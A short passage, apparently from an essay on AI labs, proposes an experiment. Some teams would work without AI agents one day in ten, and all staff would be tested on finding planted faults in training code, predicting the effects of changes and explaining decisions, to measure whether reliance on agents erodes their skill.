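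A laboratory could test the simplest of these ideas on its own staff. It could pick half of its teams at random to work without agents one day in ten. At the start and again after a year, it would have everyone work without agents for a day and ask each person to find faults planted in the training code, predict the effect of a change, and explain a recent decision. Falling scores among senior staff would suggest that they had lost skill. If junior staff barely improved, they probably never acquired it. The teams that practised would need to outperform the others by enough to justify the time spent working without agents.
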